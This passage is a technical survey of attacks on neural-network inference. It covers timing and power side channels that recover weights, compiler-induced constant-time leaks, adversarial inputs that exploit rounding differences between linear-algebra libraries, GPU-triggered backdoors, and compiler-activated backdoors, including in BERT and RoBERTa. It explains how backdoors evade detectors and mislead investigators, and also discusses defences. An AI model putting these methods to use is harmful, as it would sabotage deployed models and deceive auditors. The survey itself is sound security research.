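Many microcontrollers, the small processors in devices such as fitness trackers, have no floating-point hardware, so a software routine does each floating-point multiplication. The routine's running time can vary even when all the numbers are normal. Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021), in *Leaky Nets*, recovered networks from three such processors, using whole numbers from 0 to 255 as inputs.

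On the ATmega328P microcontroller, multiplication time depends on the two numbers' significant digits but not their exponents (the powers of two that set their scale). Maji and colleagues timed the multiplication of each of 128 possible weights by 128 inputs. Each weight had its own pattern of times, so they could identify an unknown weight's leading digits by finding the closest match.

The exponents came from the running time of ReLU, which was longer for negative numbers than for positive ones. In one example, a neuron has a bias of about −50.9 and a weight of about 0.26. The attacker holds the other inputs at zero and raises one input from 0 until the ReLU time changes, which happens at 196. At that point the weighted input cancels the bias, so the bias is about −196 times the weight. Repeating this for other inputs gives the weights relative to one another. A common scaling factor remains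 unknown, but it doesn't affect which class the model predicts.

In a small digit-recognition network, the method recovered every floating-point weight and bias with less than 1% error, and it recovered those of the whole-number and binary versions exactly. On the ATmega328P, it could also recover a user's input image. Recovering the image was difficult for floating-point networks on the other two processors, an ARM Cortex-M0+ and a RISC-V chip, because their timings varied less.

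All of this requires physical access. The researchers put a resistor in the chip's power supply and used an oscilloscope to see when each operation began and ended. They also used a trigger signal to mark the start and end of the computation and made sure other parts of the chip were idle.

Their countermeasure for multiplication gives all the weights in a layer the same exponent, so that the processor can treat them as whole numbers. On the ATmega328P, a single multiplication then took 300 cycles instead of an average of 148, but additions became faster, so the time for 25 multiply-and-add steps rose by only 25%, from 6,828 cycles to 8,541. The Cortex-M0+ and the RISC-V chip can multiply 32-bit whole numbers in hardware, and the same 25 steps fell from 8,406 cycles to 2,258 on the Cortex-M0+ and from 7,530 to 209 on the RISC-V chip. The weights also needed a quarter less storage.

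The replacement for ReLU works without comparing the number with zero. It copies the number's sign bit into every bit of an integer, inverts that integer to make a mask, and combines the mask with the original value. The mask is all zeros for a negative number, which makes the result zero, and all ones for a positive number, which leaves the value unchanged. The replacement was slower than ordinary ReLU for integers and faster for floating-point numbers.

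Neither change stops an attacker who analyses power use. Maji and colleagues could still recover the sign and size of a weight from the power drawn by their constant-time multiplication. After about 25 measurements, they could also tell positive from negative inputs to the new ReLU.

### Whether careful source code is enough

The new ReLU uses constant-time programming, which means writing code so that secret values don't affect which instructions run or which memory addresses the program uses. Cryptographers have relied on this technique for years to protect keys. However, a compiler may rewrite the code in a way that removes the protection, because compilers are designed to preserve a program's result, not its running time.

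A common exercise is to choose between two values, x and y, according to a secret bit. An ordinary `if` statement runs different instructions depending on the bit. The constant-time version uses a mask, much like the one for ReLU, and always runs the same instructions. A compiler that detects this masking pattern can turn it back into a branch.

Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, tested how often this happens in eight widely used cryptographic libraries. They compiled the libraries for six types of processor at seven optimisation levels, using nine versions of GCC and more than a dozen of LLVM, the compiler project that includes Clang. This produced 6,608 compiled programs, each containing several cryptographic functions, for a total of 44,604 tests.

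For each test they ran the function in an emulator with different secret keys and kept everything else fixed, so any difference in the instructions or memory addresses had to come from the key. They found leaks introduced by the compiler on every type of processor, with both compilers and at every optimisation level, including the recommended defaults. Some leaks were in code whose source had been formally verified to be free of them. The most common processor types, x86-64 and 64-bit ARM, were less affected, perhaps because developers check them more carefully.

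The researchers reported problems to five projects, including BoringSSL and libsodium, and two had provided fixes by publication. They didn't try to determine how many of the leaks an attacker could exploit. Some might reveal a whole key, and others might reveal nothing useful. Their method can also miss leaks, because it compares only eight runs per test.

Schneider and colleagues tested no models, so their results apply to machine-learning code only by analogy. The analogy seems close for the masked ReLU, which uses the kind of arithmetic that compilers recognise. Most model code is probably more vulnerable, because linear algebra libraries are written for speed and generally aren't designed to run in constant time.

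The study also left out instructions whose running time depends on their inputs, such as a multiplication with a subnormal result. A matrix multiplication can run the same instructions on the same addresses every time and still reveal its weights through the 114-cycle delay. Checking the compiled program for secret-dependent branches would not find this leak.

### How compilation changes the attack

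A deep-learning compiler can make some of these attacks harder without being designed to. If it merges neighbouring operations, the attacker can no longer count one matrix multiplication per layer. If auto-tuning picks the block size, the attacker can't look it up in the library's source code. Such details matter, since MKL's different code for small matrices was enough to defeat Prime+Probe on ResNet-50, though Flush+Reload still worked. But optimisation is not a reliable way to keep a model secret, because a change made for speed could just as easily expose more, and *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) targets optimised networks.

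Compiler settings can also determine which multiplication code an attacker observes. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) attacked a network on an ARM Cortex-M4 chip with floating-point hardware. Their test kit's default compiler option, `-mfloat-abi=soft`, left that hardware unused and sent every multiplication to a software routine.

They measured power rather than time. They first made 50,000 recordings with known weights to learn how power use varied with the number of ones in the binary form of a product. They then recorded the network with an unknown weight and searched for the value that best explained the measurements. The wrong values that were hardest to rule out were the true weight divided by a power of two, because these give products with the same significant digits.

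With 171 recordings, the attack found all 32 bits of the weight in 99% of trials, and with 263 or more it succeeded in every trial. Older power attacks often recovered only part of a floating-point weight's precision. However, Fillo and colleagues recovered only the first weight in the first layer, where the attacker chooses the input directly. They also used the same physical board for the practice recordings and the attack. A thief could not do this with a stolen device if its weights could not be changed.

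All of these experiments used CPUs or microcontrollers. GPUs and other parallel chips run many operations at once, which makes it much harder to time a single operation. Maji and colleagues expected this difficulty with custom accelerators, but thought larger tables and carefully chosen inputs might overcome it.

### Defences that change the answer

Removing a leak can affect the model's results. For example, giving every weight in a layer the same exponent reduces precision. A weight about a thousand times smaller than the largest one loses roughly ten of its significant binary digits.

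Another defence is to run the operations in a random order, so that an attacker can't tell which weight a measurement belongs to. In *BlackJack*, Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues (2023) found that shuffling in software leaks the order, so they designed a small hardware unit to do the shuffling. It increased the microcontroller's chip area by 2.46% and its running time by 0.56%. Their attack experiments used fixed-point numbers, which normally give the same sum in any order. Floating-point sums can change with the order, so a model whose top two answers have nearly equal scores could change its answer from one run to the next.

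Flush-to-zero is the simplest defence against the subnormal attack. It removes the 114-cycle delay because the processor no longer needs the slow path. Gongye and colleagues warn that it reduces accuracy and may not suit every application. They also note that normal floating-point operations have weaker timing leaks. On a microcontroller whose software multiplication time varies with the digits of normal numbers, flushing subnormals would not remove the leak.

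Flushing should cause a negligible loss of accuracy in a network like the one attacked, because each flush discards so little. The risk is greater for other code in the same thread, such as an iterative algorithm. An operator can limit that risk by running the model in its own thread and turning on flushing only there.

The accidental flushing that Dolan-Gavitt traced to gevent would have given the same protection. A CPU-based service that loaded an old version of gevent before starting its model threads was probably safe from the subnormal attack, and upgrading to the corrected version would bring the delay back.

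## Predictions that depend on the linear algebra library or the GPU

Rounding differences between linear algebra libraries or GPUs can change the label a classifier assigns, but without an attacker this happens only to rare inputs that lie almost exactly on a decision boundary. Two studies led by Jonas Möller of TU Berlin show that an attacker can cause it deliberately. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025, the attacker alters only the image. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, a preprint posted in January 2026, describes an attack that alters only the model.

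### Why correct libraries disagree

The BLAS interface began in 1979 with 38 routines. It defines the inputs and outputs of each operation but leaves the order of the steps to the implementer. Möller and colleagues cite a 2002 revision that allows any algorithm whose results are "close enough to the usual algorithms presented in a standard book on matrix computations". Implementers can therefore use different block sizes, and even Strassen's algorithm, which needs fewer multiplications than the textbook method.

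The block size changes how a library groups its additions, because the library adds up the products in each block before combining the block totals. For example, if results are again rounded to three significant digits and the four products are 1.00, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.004, a library with blocks of four adds them from left to right and gets 1.00. A library with blocks of two gets 1.00 from the first pair and 0.008 from the second, and their sum of 1.008 rounds to 1.01. Both libraries comply with the standard, although the exact answer is 1.012.

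On a GPU, the library controls only part of the order in which numbers are added. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), software decides how to combine small matrix tiles, but the circuits that multiply the tiles add up the products in an order that software can't change. Two generations of GPU can therefore give different results even when the software groups the tiles the same way. Some GPU routines also let parallel workers add to a shared total as soon as they finish, so the order can change between runs on the same chip.

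Newer standards leave similar gaps. MXFP4 is a 4-bit number format for AI chips in which 32 numbers share one scale. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the MXFP4 specification lets implementers choose the order of additions, the rounding and the precision of the running total.

These differences seldom change a label by accident. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) compared two ways of grouping the work on a GPU in 10,000 trials with random matrices. The scores differed slightly, but the top class never changed. The text classifiers in *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) also assigned the same labels when the backend changed, although their scores differed.

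Inputs near a decision boundary are more fragile. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) found that the order of additions alone could cause a misclassification there. It estimated that standard robustness tests may overstate a model's robustness by up to 4.6% because they ignore this effect. An attacker would need to find or create inputs near the boundary.

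### Images that fall between two libraries

Möller and colleagues call an input a Chimera example if each of the libraries being compared gives it a different label. With two libraries, this means they disagree. The paper also shows images that three libraries label in three different ways.

The definition also requires that the input be one the model could really receive, which makes the search much harder. In an ordinary digital image, each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Software usually converts these to numbers between 0 and 1, so one step in colour is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are only about 0.00000006 apart, so roughly 66,000 of them fit into a single colour step.

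The regions where two libraries disagree are often far narrower than one step in an 8-bit colour value. Möller and colleagues measured them in units in the last place (ULPs), where one ULP is the distance from one floating-point number to the next. For pairs of CPU libraries, the regions rarely extended beyond 100 ULPs. An attacker who could send any floating-point input could approach the decision boundary in tiny steps. With 8-bit images, the attacker has to find a valid image that falls inside one of these regions. Such images exist because an image has thousands of colour values, which can be combined in an enormous number of ways.

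An ordinary adversarial attack uses the model's gradient, which shows how to change the pixels to raise the score of a chosen class. Rounding differences have no useful gradient, since they jump irregularly from one input to the next. Möller and colleagues got round this by making the libraries compete:

1. Using one library, the attacker moves an image close to a decision boundary, in 2,000 steps.
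2. Each library then gets a different target class. In the experiments, one library's target was the true class and the other's was a random wrong class.
3. The attacker rounds the current image to the nearest valid 8-bit image and runs it on both libraries. If the labels differ, the search is over.
4. If they agree, the attacker computes a gradient for each library at the rounded image, averages the two and moves an unrounded copy of the image accordingly. The search then returns to step 3, for up to 3,000 rounds.

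The image stays near the boundary between the classes because each library pulls it towards its own class. The unrounded copy lets small movements add up to a whole colour step. Between CPU libraries on one of the datasets, taking the gradient at the rounded image found about 2.2 times as many Chimera examples as taking it at the unrounded image.

### Success rates for six libraries

The experiments covered OpenBLAS, BLIS, Eigen, Intel MKL, Apple Accelerate and Nvidia cuBLAS, all running under PyTorch with 32-bit numbers. Möller and colleagues used three image datasets:

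- Fashion-MNIST contains small grey pictures of clothing. The model had two fully connected layers and an accuracy of 82.32%.
- CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes. The model was a convolutional network with about 1.1 million parameters and an accuracy of 80.75%.
- ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. The model was EfficientNetV2-S, a public network with an accuracy of 84.2%.

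For each pair of libraries, the search started from 1,024 test images, or 128 for ImageNet. The table gives the share of these images that led to a Chimera example.

| Libraries compared | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of OpenBLAS, BLIS, MKL and Eigen | 16–22% | 9–16% | 27–35% |
| Apple Accelerate and one of those four | 16–21% | 12–18% | 30–44% |
| Nvidia cuBLAS and any other | 17–24% | 95–96% | 100% |

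Only the first row isolates the effect of the library, because its four libraries ran on the same Intel processor. Accelerate ran on a MacBook Air and cuBLAS on an Nvidia RTX 3090 GPU, so the hardware differed too.

The very high rates for cuBLAS probably have more to do with convolutions than with matrix multiplication. Möller and colleagues looked at PyTorch's code and found that all the CPU versions appear to share one convolution routine and so differ only in the fully connected layers, while the GPU version has its own. The Fashion-MNIST model contains no convolutions, and the GPU stood out very little on that dataset. On recent Nvidia GPUs, PyTorch also reduces the precision of convolution inputs by default. This would widen the gap if it was on, but the paper reports full 32-bit precision in all experiments.

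Simpler searches did much worse. One started with two images from different classes and repeatedly halved the distance between them until it reached the boundary. It succeeded in less than 0.1% of attempts between CPU libraries and in 18.14% between a CPU and the GPU on CIFAR-10. A method that Schlögl and colleagues had designed to identify processors from borderline inputs succeeded in only 1.41% of attempts between CPU libraries, but in 67.38% between a CPU and the GPU.

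The success rates count any disagreement between libraries, whichever one gives the wrong label, so an attacker who needs a particular machine to mislabel the image may succeed less often. The experiments ran one image at a time because larger batches would have introduced their own rounding differences.

### Noise that the attacker can't predict

Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples to make it more robust, cut the attack's success by only 30–40%. The attacker could recover some of that loss by taking more steps to reach the boundary.

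Möller and colleagues instead propose adding tiny noise to every input before the model sees it. A random-number generator computes the noise from the input and a secret key. The same image always gets the same noise, so the model's answers stay repeatable, but an attacker without the key can't predict the exact image the model will see. They set the noise to 1,000 ULPs for Fashion-MNIST and 100,000 for CIFAR-10, to match the widest regions of disagreement they had measured.

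They then repeated the attack, assuming that the attacker knew everything except the key and practised with a key of their own. The success rate fell to zero on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it fell to zero between CPUs and the GPU, but 0.69% of attempts still worked between CPU libraries.

The defence needs no retraining, and it didn't reduce accuracy on the test images. For a bright pixel, 100,000 ULPs is about one and a half colour steps, which is too little to matter for most pictures. The main practical difficulty is probably keeping the key secret. A company can do this on its own servers, but a model on a customer's phone would need the key stored there too. The libraries still produce different predictions for some inputs; the noise only stops an attacker from targeting them. Konrad Rieck, who leads the research group, acknowledges in BIFOLD's *Even the smallest number can make a big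 difference* that the underlying weakness can't easily be eliminated.

### A backdoor with the GPU as its trigger

In a hardware-triggered backdoor attack, the attacker supplies the model, for example by uploading it to Hugging Face. The attacker picks an image in advance and wants the model to misclassify it on one type of GPU, classify it correctly on another, and otherwise work as before. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes a related attack in which compiling the model activates the backdoor.

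The attacker first moves the decision boundary close to the chosen image. Working on a single GPU, the attacker adjusts the weights to reduce a combined loss with three parts:

- The first is the gap between the two highest logits for the chosen image. Reducing it brings the top two classes towards a tie.
- The second is a penalty that applies if the original class is no longer on top.
- The third is the squared distance between the new weights and the original ones, which keeps the change small.

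This is ordinary gradient training, with 500 steps in each round. The image ends up very close to the model's decision boundary, but at this point both GPUs may still give it the same label.

The next step is to change the rounding until the GPUs disagree. Gradients don't help with this, so Möller and colleagues used trial and error. In each round they produced 256 variants of the model and tested them on both GPUs. For half of the variants, they reordered some neurons and rearranged the next layer's weights to match. This leaves the model unchanged in exact arithmetic, but it changes the order in which terms are added, which can change the rounding. For the other half, they flipped five bits somewhere in the weights, which changes the model slightly even in exact arithmetic. They discarded any variant that lost more than 5% of the original performance. If no variant worked, they went back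 to the first step, for up to six rounds in total.

Moving the boundary accounts for much of the success rate. In a test on a vision transformer (ViT), an image model built around attention, this step alone succeeded 56% of the time. Adding the reordering raised this to 90%, adding the bit flips instead raised it to 94%, and adding both raised it to 96%.

### Five GPUs and one matching pair

The tests covered five devices. Four were different types of Nvidia GPU (the H100, A100, A40 and Quadro RTX 6000), and the fifth was an A100 running Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG), which divides one physical card into several virtual ones. The models were ViT and two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S. Möller and colleagues attacked each pair of devices 100 times, with a different random ImageNet picture each time.

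The "pairs" columns below give each device's average over its four pairings, in 32-bit precision. The "alone" columns come from a harder test, in which that device had to misclassify the image while all the others classified it correctly.

| GPU | ViT, pairs | ResNet, pairs | EfficientNet, pairs | ViT, alone | ResNet, alone | EfficientNet, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 64% | 99% | 94% |
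| A100 | 98% | 75% | 100% | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| A100 with MIG | 98% | 75% | 100% | 93% | not tested | 94% |
| A40 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 90% | 97% |
| Quadro RTX 6000 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 66% | 96% | 99% |

A single pair accounts for the two 75% figures. On ResNet, the A100 gave bit-identical results with and without MIG, leaving no difference for the attack to exploit. The attack failed every time on that pair and succeeded every time on the other three, which averages to 75%. On the other two models, MIG changed the arithmetic enough for the attack to work, even on the same chip. In the 16-bit formats, the ResNet averages were 75.75% and 75.50%. Since every other pair was at 100%, these averages imply three and two successes in 100, respectively, on the supposedly matching pair, so the match may not be perfect in those formats.

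The backdoored models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so a customer who measured accuracy on a test set would be unlikely to notice the backdoor.

Using 32-bit numbers did not prevent the attack, although earlier research had suggested higher precision as a remedy for differences between machines. ViT was only slightly harder to attack in 32-bit precision than in the 16-bit formats, where the average success rates were at least 99.75%. Higher precision shrinks the rounding differences, which makes accidental flips rarer, but an attacker who controls the weights can also shrink the gap between the top two classes.

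The attack succeeded more than half the time with up to four images in the same model, but was ineffective with five. Each image needs its own local change to the decision boundary, and these changes can conflict with one another or damage the model's general performance.

Möller and colleagues also looked for the layers where the GPUs' results diverge. They ran the first few layers on one GPU, then copied the intermediate values to the other and ran the remaining layers there. They varied the layer at which they switched GPUs to see which layers changed the result. Between an A100 and an H100, most of the difference in ViT came from the first layer, the only one with a convolution. In the other two models, the difference built up gradually over many layers.

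Securing ViT's first layer may not protect it, because the attack also worked on pairs of GPUs that compute that layer identically. Allowing the attacker to alter only that layer lowered the success rate from 96% to just 95%. A change there can make the image's label depend on small differences in later layers.

### Which defences remove the backdoor

Random noise in the image had little effect on the backdoor up to about 1,000 ULPs, but the backdoor soon failed as the noise increased beyond that. For a bright pixel, 1,000 ULPs is less than 2% of one colour step. Saving the image again as a JPEG or resizing it with a different library can change a pixel by a whole step or more, so the backdoor would probably not survive either unless the attacker had allowed for it.

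Changing the batch size was unreliable. Depending on the model and the GPUs, the success rate stayed near 100%, fell to about 50% or 20%, or dropped to nearly zero. An operator couldn't tell in advance which would happen.

Switching a 32-bit model to mixed precision, in which some operations use a 16-bit format, reduced the attack's success rate to about 25% for ViT, 20% for EfficientNet and 10% for ResNet. However, the attacker in this test had prepared the backdoor for 32-bit arithmetic. The attack also worked on models in 16-bit formats when the attacker targeted those formats from the start.

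A little extra training was much more effective. After one step on 256 ordinary ImageNet pictures, the backdoor survived in 5.98% of cases for ViT, 0.34% for ResNet and none for EfficientNet. After three steps, the figure for ViT was 0.62%. Even a small update moves the boundary by more than the tiny distance the backdoor depends on. Möller and colleagues recommend this kind of change to the model. The operator needs some suitable training data and would have to repeat any validation already done on the model.

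### Making the machines agree

Another approach is to remove the differences between machines. Intel's MKL has an option that keeps its results reproducible, but *Reproducibility of Parallel Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient in Hybrid Programming Environments* (2020) cites a test in which the option almost doubled the time large sums took. The option doesn't make MKL's results match those of other companies' libraries. Batch-invariant kernels, which keep the order of additions the same for every batch size, don't make results match across libraries either.

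Rhyner and colleagues explain that machines from different makers can produce different bits even when they add numbers in the same order, because the makers round intermediate results differently in low-precision arithmetic. Their solution is to round only at the end, because an exact sum doesn't depend on the order of additions.

Getting identical results on different GPUs is easier than it sounds for 4-bit numbers. Every product in the sum is a whole-number multiple of a small common unit. If the absolute values of the products add up to less than 2^24 units, a 32-bit running total can hold every partial sum exactly, so the order of addition doesn't change the result. CertiSum checks this condition with a fast test and uses a slower exact calculation where the test can't confirm it. In 200 steps of training a language model with eight billion parameters, it produced identical bits on an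 AMD GPU and an Nvidia GPU. With larger inputs, it made each training step 11.8% to 60.5% slower than the ordinary 4-bit version.

The shortcut wouldn't help the image classifiers in the two attacks, because multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers can give a product with 48 significant binary digits, and the format holds only 24.

An option that takes less computation is to look for near-ties. Suppose two machines' logits never differ by more than ε. If the top class leads the second by more than 2ε on one machine, it must also lead on the other, because at worst the top score falls by ε and the second rises by ε. Any input that the machines classify differently therefore has a lead of 2ε or less. A service could flag inputs with leads this small and rerun them on one reference machine or send them to a person.

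*Same Text, Different Prediction* tested a check of this kind on text classifiers whose answers varied with how the service processed the requests. Rerunning the 22.45% of requests with the smallest leads caught all 44 disagreements. The test did not involve an attacker. An attacker who supplies the model might be able to make its rounding errors unusually large. An operator would have to measure ε on the model in use, and a value measured on ordinary inputs might be too low for a crafted input.

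### What an attacker gains

Both attacks require detailed knowledge of the target. To make a Chimera example, the attacker needs the model's weights and the libraries on both machines. To plant a hardware-triggered backdoor, the attacker has to supply or alter the model, know which GPUs the victim uses and have access to GPUs of the same types. The attacker also needs to know the exact pixels that will reach the model. Both studies used a batch size of one.

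Möller and colleagues argue that operators shouldn't rely on keeping their set-up secret, because few people treat such details as sensitive. An outsider can work out the set-up of some systems, as Wimbauer and colleagues did with language models, although their method wouldn't directly help someone attack an image classifier.

An attacker with this much access could usually make an ordinary adversarial example instead. The search for a Chimera example even begins like a standard adversarial attack. When Möller and colleagues tried a well-known standard attack on CIFAR-10, a CPU and the GPU labeled its images differently only 1.76% of the time, and two CPU libraries never did. This consistency helps an attacker who just wants a wrong label, since the attack works whichever library the victim uses.

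The same objection applies to the backdoor. A malicious supplier could instead plant a conventional backdoor that responds to a pattern in the input and works on any number of images and any GPU. The hardware-triggered version works on at most a handful of images, and one step of training usually removes it.

An attacker can exploit differences between libraries or GPUs to produce a model or an image that behaves properly on the machine where someone examines it. Suppose a company filters uploaded pictures on H100 GPUs and a forbidden picture gets through. An engineer reruns the filter on a workstation with an A40, sees it block the picture and concludes that the log must be wrong. BIFOLD mentions that attackers could use conflicting predictions to hide their traces.

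This advantage probably matters more after an incident than before it. An ordinary backdoor tied to one image would also pass the usual tests before deployment, because nobody would think to test that image. The hardware trigger helps the attacker once someone becomes suspicious and reruns the image on a workstation with a different GPU. Even then, an engineer who looked at the scores as well as the label could see that the correct label led the wrong one by only a tiny margin.

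Chimera examples are more clearly useful to an attacker when two machines check the same input. A phone might screen a photo with Apple Accelerate before uploading it to a server that classifies it with cuBLAS. An attacker might want the phone to label the photo harmless and the server to label it as something else, which an adversarial example that gets the same label everywhere can't achieve. An auditor who reruns a disputed decision on different hardware has a similar problem, because a different answer could come from an attack, an accident or a false record. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that differences between implementations also matter for programs that certify a network's robustness.

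Möller's two studies tested only image classifiers, and neither attacked a live service. Möller's research group, Machine Learning and Security in Berlin, has since started DISTEL, a project that runs until 2029 and will compare how language models behave across software and hardware. For now, anyone investigating a suspicious prediction should rerun it on the same type of GPU, with the same library versions and batch size. They also need the exact numbers that entered the model, because a saved copy of the image may differ from them enough to stop the backdoor from working.

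## Hidden behaviour that appears only after a model is compiled

A model's answers can also change on a single machine if its owner tests one version and runs another. Developers usually check a model in the framework they wrote it in, then pass it to a deep-learning compiler to make it faster. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Simin Chen and colleagues at Columbia University and the University of Southern California built image classifiers that ignored a small patch in the corner of a picture until they were compiled, after which the patch made them give a label of the attacker's choice. The compilers were official, unmodified versions.

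### How a compiler rewrites a model

*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) describes the three stages of torch.compile, PyTorch's own compiler. TorchDynamo analyses the Python program and collects its PyTorch operations into a graph. TorchInductor turns the graph into low-level code. GCC or Clang then compiles that code for a CPU, or Triton compiles it for a GPU.

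Operator fusion is one of the main ways a compiler saves time. Without it, each operation has its own kernel, which reads its input from memory and writes its output back. Fusing two neighbouring operations into a single kernel means the intermediate result doesn't have to be written to memory and read back, and the processor has fewer kernels to start. The compiler can also do arithmetic in advance if it involves only constants.

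Chen and colleagues compiled a small example with TVM. The original model calculates ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0. Everything except x is fixed, so the compiler works out the constants once and replaces the expression with 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are the same in ordinary algebra.

They can differ once the computer rounds. Suppose again that each result keeps three significant digits, and let x be 7.04. In the original, 0.704 + 0.3 = 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and subtracting 0.1 leaves 0.900. The compiled version adds 0.704 and 0.2 and gets 0.904. The exact answer is 0.904, so here the compiled model is the more accurate one. A compiler can therefore change a model's results without making a mistake. (It can also make real mistakes, such as the XLA fault that affected Anthropic's service.)

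### Three meanings of "the same model"

Chen and colleagues define three ways in which a compiled model C could be equivalent to the original model M:

- *Semantic equivalence* means that M and C give exactly the same scores for every possible input.
- *Decision equivalence* means that they give the same label for every possible input, even if the scores differ.
- *Observable decision equivalence* means that they give the same label for every input in a finite sample, usually a random one.

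Only the last of these is practical to check by testing, because nobody can run every possible image through a model.

The researchers compared three image classifiers with their compiled versions on 100 random test images. They used three compilers (torch.compile, TVM and Microsoft's ONNX Runtime) on an Intel CPU and an Nvidia GPU. The original and compiled models always assigned the same labels, but their scores differed in all 18 combinations of classifier, compiler and processor, so none of the compilers achieved semantic equivalence.

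The paper reports a largest deviation of between 10^−12 and 10^−6 for each combination. The smaller figures are puzzling because neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers close to 1 are about 10^−7 apart. The paper's table lists logarithms. If these are natural rather than base-10 logarithms, the deviations range from about 0.00001 to 0.002, which seems more plausible.

A hundred images is also a small sample. Even if 3% of all images changed label, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no change in 100. On the larger test sets later in the same paper, classifiers that nobody had tampered with gave a different label after compilation for up to 0.06% of images. So decision equivalence fails in rare cases even without an attacker.

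### Turning a tiny deviation into a switch

In the DcL-BD ("deep learning compiler backdoor") attack, the attacker trains a classifier and uploads it to a public site such as Hugging Face. A victim downloads it, checks its accuracy, perhaps scans it for backdoors, and then compiles it for use in an app. The attacker needs a copy of the compiler, which is usually free to download, but has no access to the victim's machine.

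Compilation normally causes a deviation far too small to change a label. Chen and colleagues therefore split the network in two at its first activation layer, which applies a function such as ReLU that treats a number just below zero very differently from one just above.

An example with invented numbers shows how this helps the attacker. Suppose the patch raises the input to one neuron's ReLU to 5.000001 in the original model and 5.000003 in the compiled one, while ordinary pictures never raise it above 4. The attacker changes the model to subtract 5.000002 just before the ReLU. With the patch present, the ReLU in the original model now receives −0.000001 and returns zero, while the one in the compiled model receives 0.000001 and passes it on. Later layers can multiply this tiny number until it determines the label.

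The attacker then trains the later layers on pictures with and without the patch, using both the original and the compiled model. The training target is the attacker's label when the patch appears in the compiled model, and the correct label in the other three cases. Ordinary pictures stay below the threshold in both versions, so the later layers receive nearly identical inputs and give the same answers.

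Each step was necessary. When the researchers left out either the patch design or the threshold, the patch worked about 66% of the time both before and after compilation. That makes it an ordinary backdoor, which testing the original model could expose. When they left out the final training, accuracy on normal pictures fell to about 38%.

### Results before and after compilation

The main experiments covered six classifiers with the same three compilers and two types of hardware, 36 combinations in all. Each row of the table gives the range over the six compiler and hardware pairs. The "patch works" columns show how often the model gave the attacker's label to a picture with the patch.

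| Model and dataset | Classes | Patch works before compiling | Patch works after compiling | Same label on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.39–10.80% | 100% | 99.98–100% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9.74–9.98% | 100% | 99.97–100% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.26–1.45% | 99.99–100% | 99.96–100% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.97–1.05% | 99.94–99.98% | 99.92–99.98% |
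| ResNet34, Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.59–1.86% | 99.88–100% | 99.91–99.99% |
| ResNeXt29, Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.60–1.07% | 96.64–100% | 99.92–100% |

Before compilation, the patch did little or no better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes, 1% with a hundred and 0.5% with two hundred. The abstract reports 100% for both the success rate after compilation and the agreement on clean pictures, slightly above the detailed results. The patch works on almost any picture, unlike Möller and colleagues' hardware-triggered backdoors, which need images chosen in advance.

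The attack lowers accuracy somewhat. The largest drop was for VGG16 on the GPU with torch.compile, where the attacked model scored 90.09% on clean pictures and a normally trained one scored 93.04%. A victim probably wouldn't notice, because they have no clean copy of the model to compare it with.

Chen and colleagues also ran four backdoor detectors (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) on the models before compilation. The attacked models scored close to clean models, while a conventional backdoor called BELT stood out. This is expected, because the patch has almost no effect on the uncompiled model. These tests give little evidence about whether the same detectors would find the backdoor in the compiled version.

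An attacker who guesses the wrong compiler may still succeed. Results varied a lot between combinations, but the attack using a VGG19 model prepared for ONNX Runtime on a CPU succeeded 100% of the time in every other setting tested. Attacks were generally more likely to transfer to CPUs than to GPUs.

The attacker can also limit the backdoor to one compiler and type of hardware. One ConvNet was designed to respond to the patch only after compilation with torch.compile for the GPU. The patch worked 99.79% of the time in that setting and at most 10.80% in the other five, so someone who checked the model by compiling it with TVM would have found nothing wrong.

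The method also worked on a ConvNet with two more compilers, Nvidia's TensorRT and the MLIR-based IREE, and on two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. For the text models, the trigger was an ordinary-looking sentence or code comment. It worked 99% of the time after compilation and between 1% and 19% of the time before. Higher precision appears to make the attack harder, as the success rate was lower with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit or 16-bit ones.

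### "Natural triggers" in popular models

Chen and colleagues also claim, more broadly, that compilers may be putting backdoors into models nobody has attacked. They took the 100 image classifiers on Hugging Face with the most monthly downloads in January 2025, compiled them with torch.compile on a GPU, and reported "natural triggers" in 31 of them. One model in the study, Microsoft's ResNet-50, had about 230 million downloads.

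To find a trigger, the researchers start with an ordinary ImageNet picture and use the original model's gradient to change it until the two highest logits are almost equal. They then check whether compilation changes the label. If it does, they gradually remove the least important pixels for as long as the label still changes in at least 80% of trials, and the remaining pixels form the trigger.

These triggers are very large. In one published example, the search removed 25,373 pixels. If the picture was 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for such models, the trigger still covered about half of it. The DcL-BD patch was only 8 pixels wide and sat in a corner.

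I think "backdoor" is the wrong word for the natural triggers, because no attacker planted them. A backdoor also normally forces a chosen label onto pictures that the model would otherwise classify correctly. The natural triggers start from a picture that the search has already moved to a near-tie between labels, so the original model's label is hardly more trustworthy than the compiled model's. They are more like the Chimera examples that a search can find between two linear algebra libraries.

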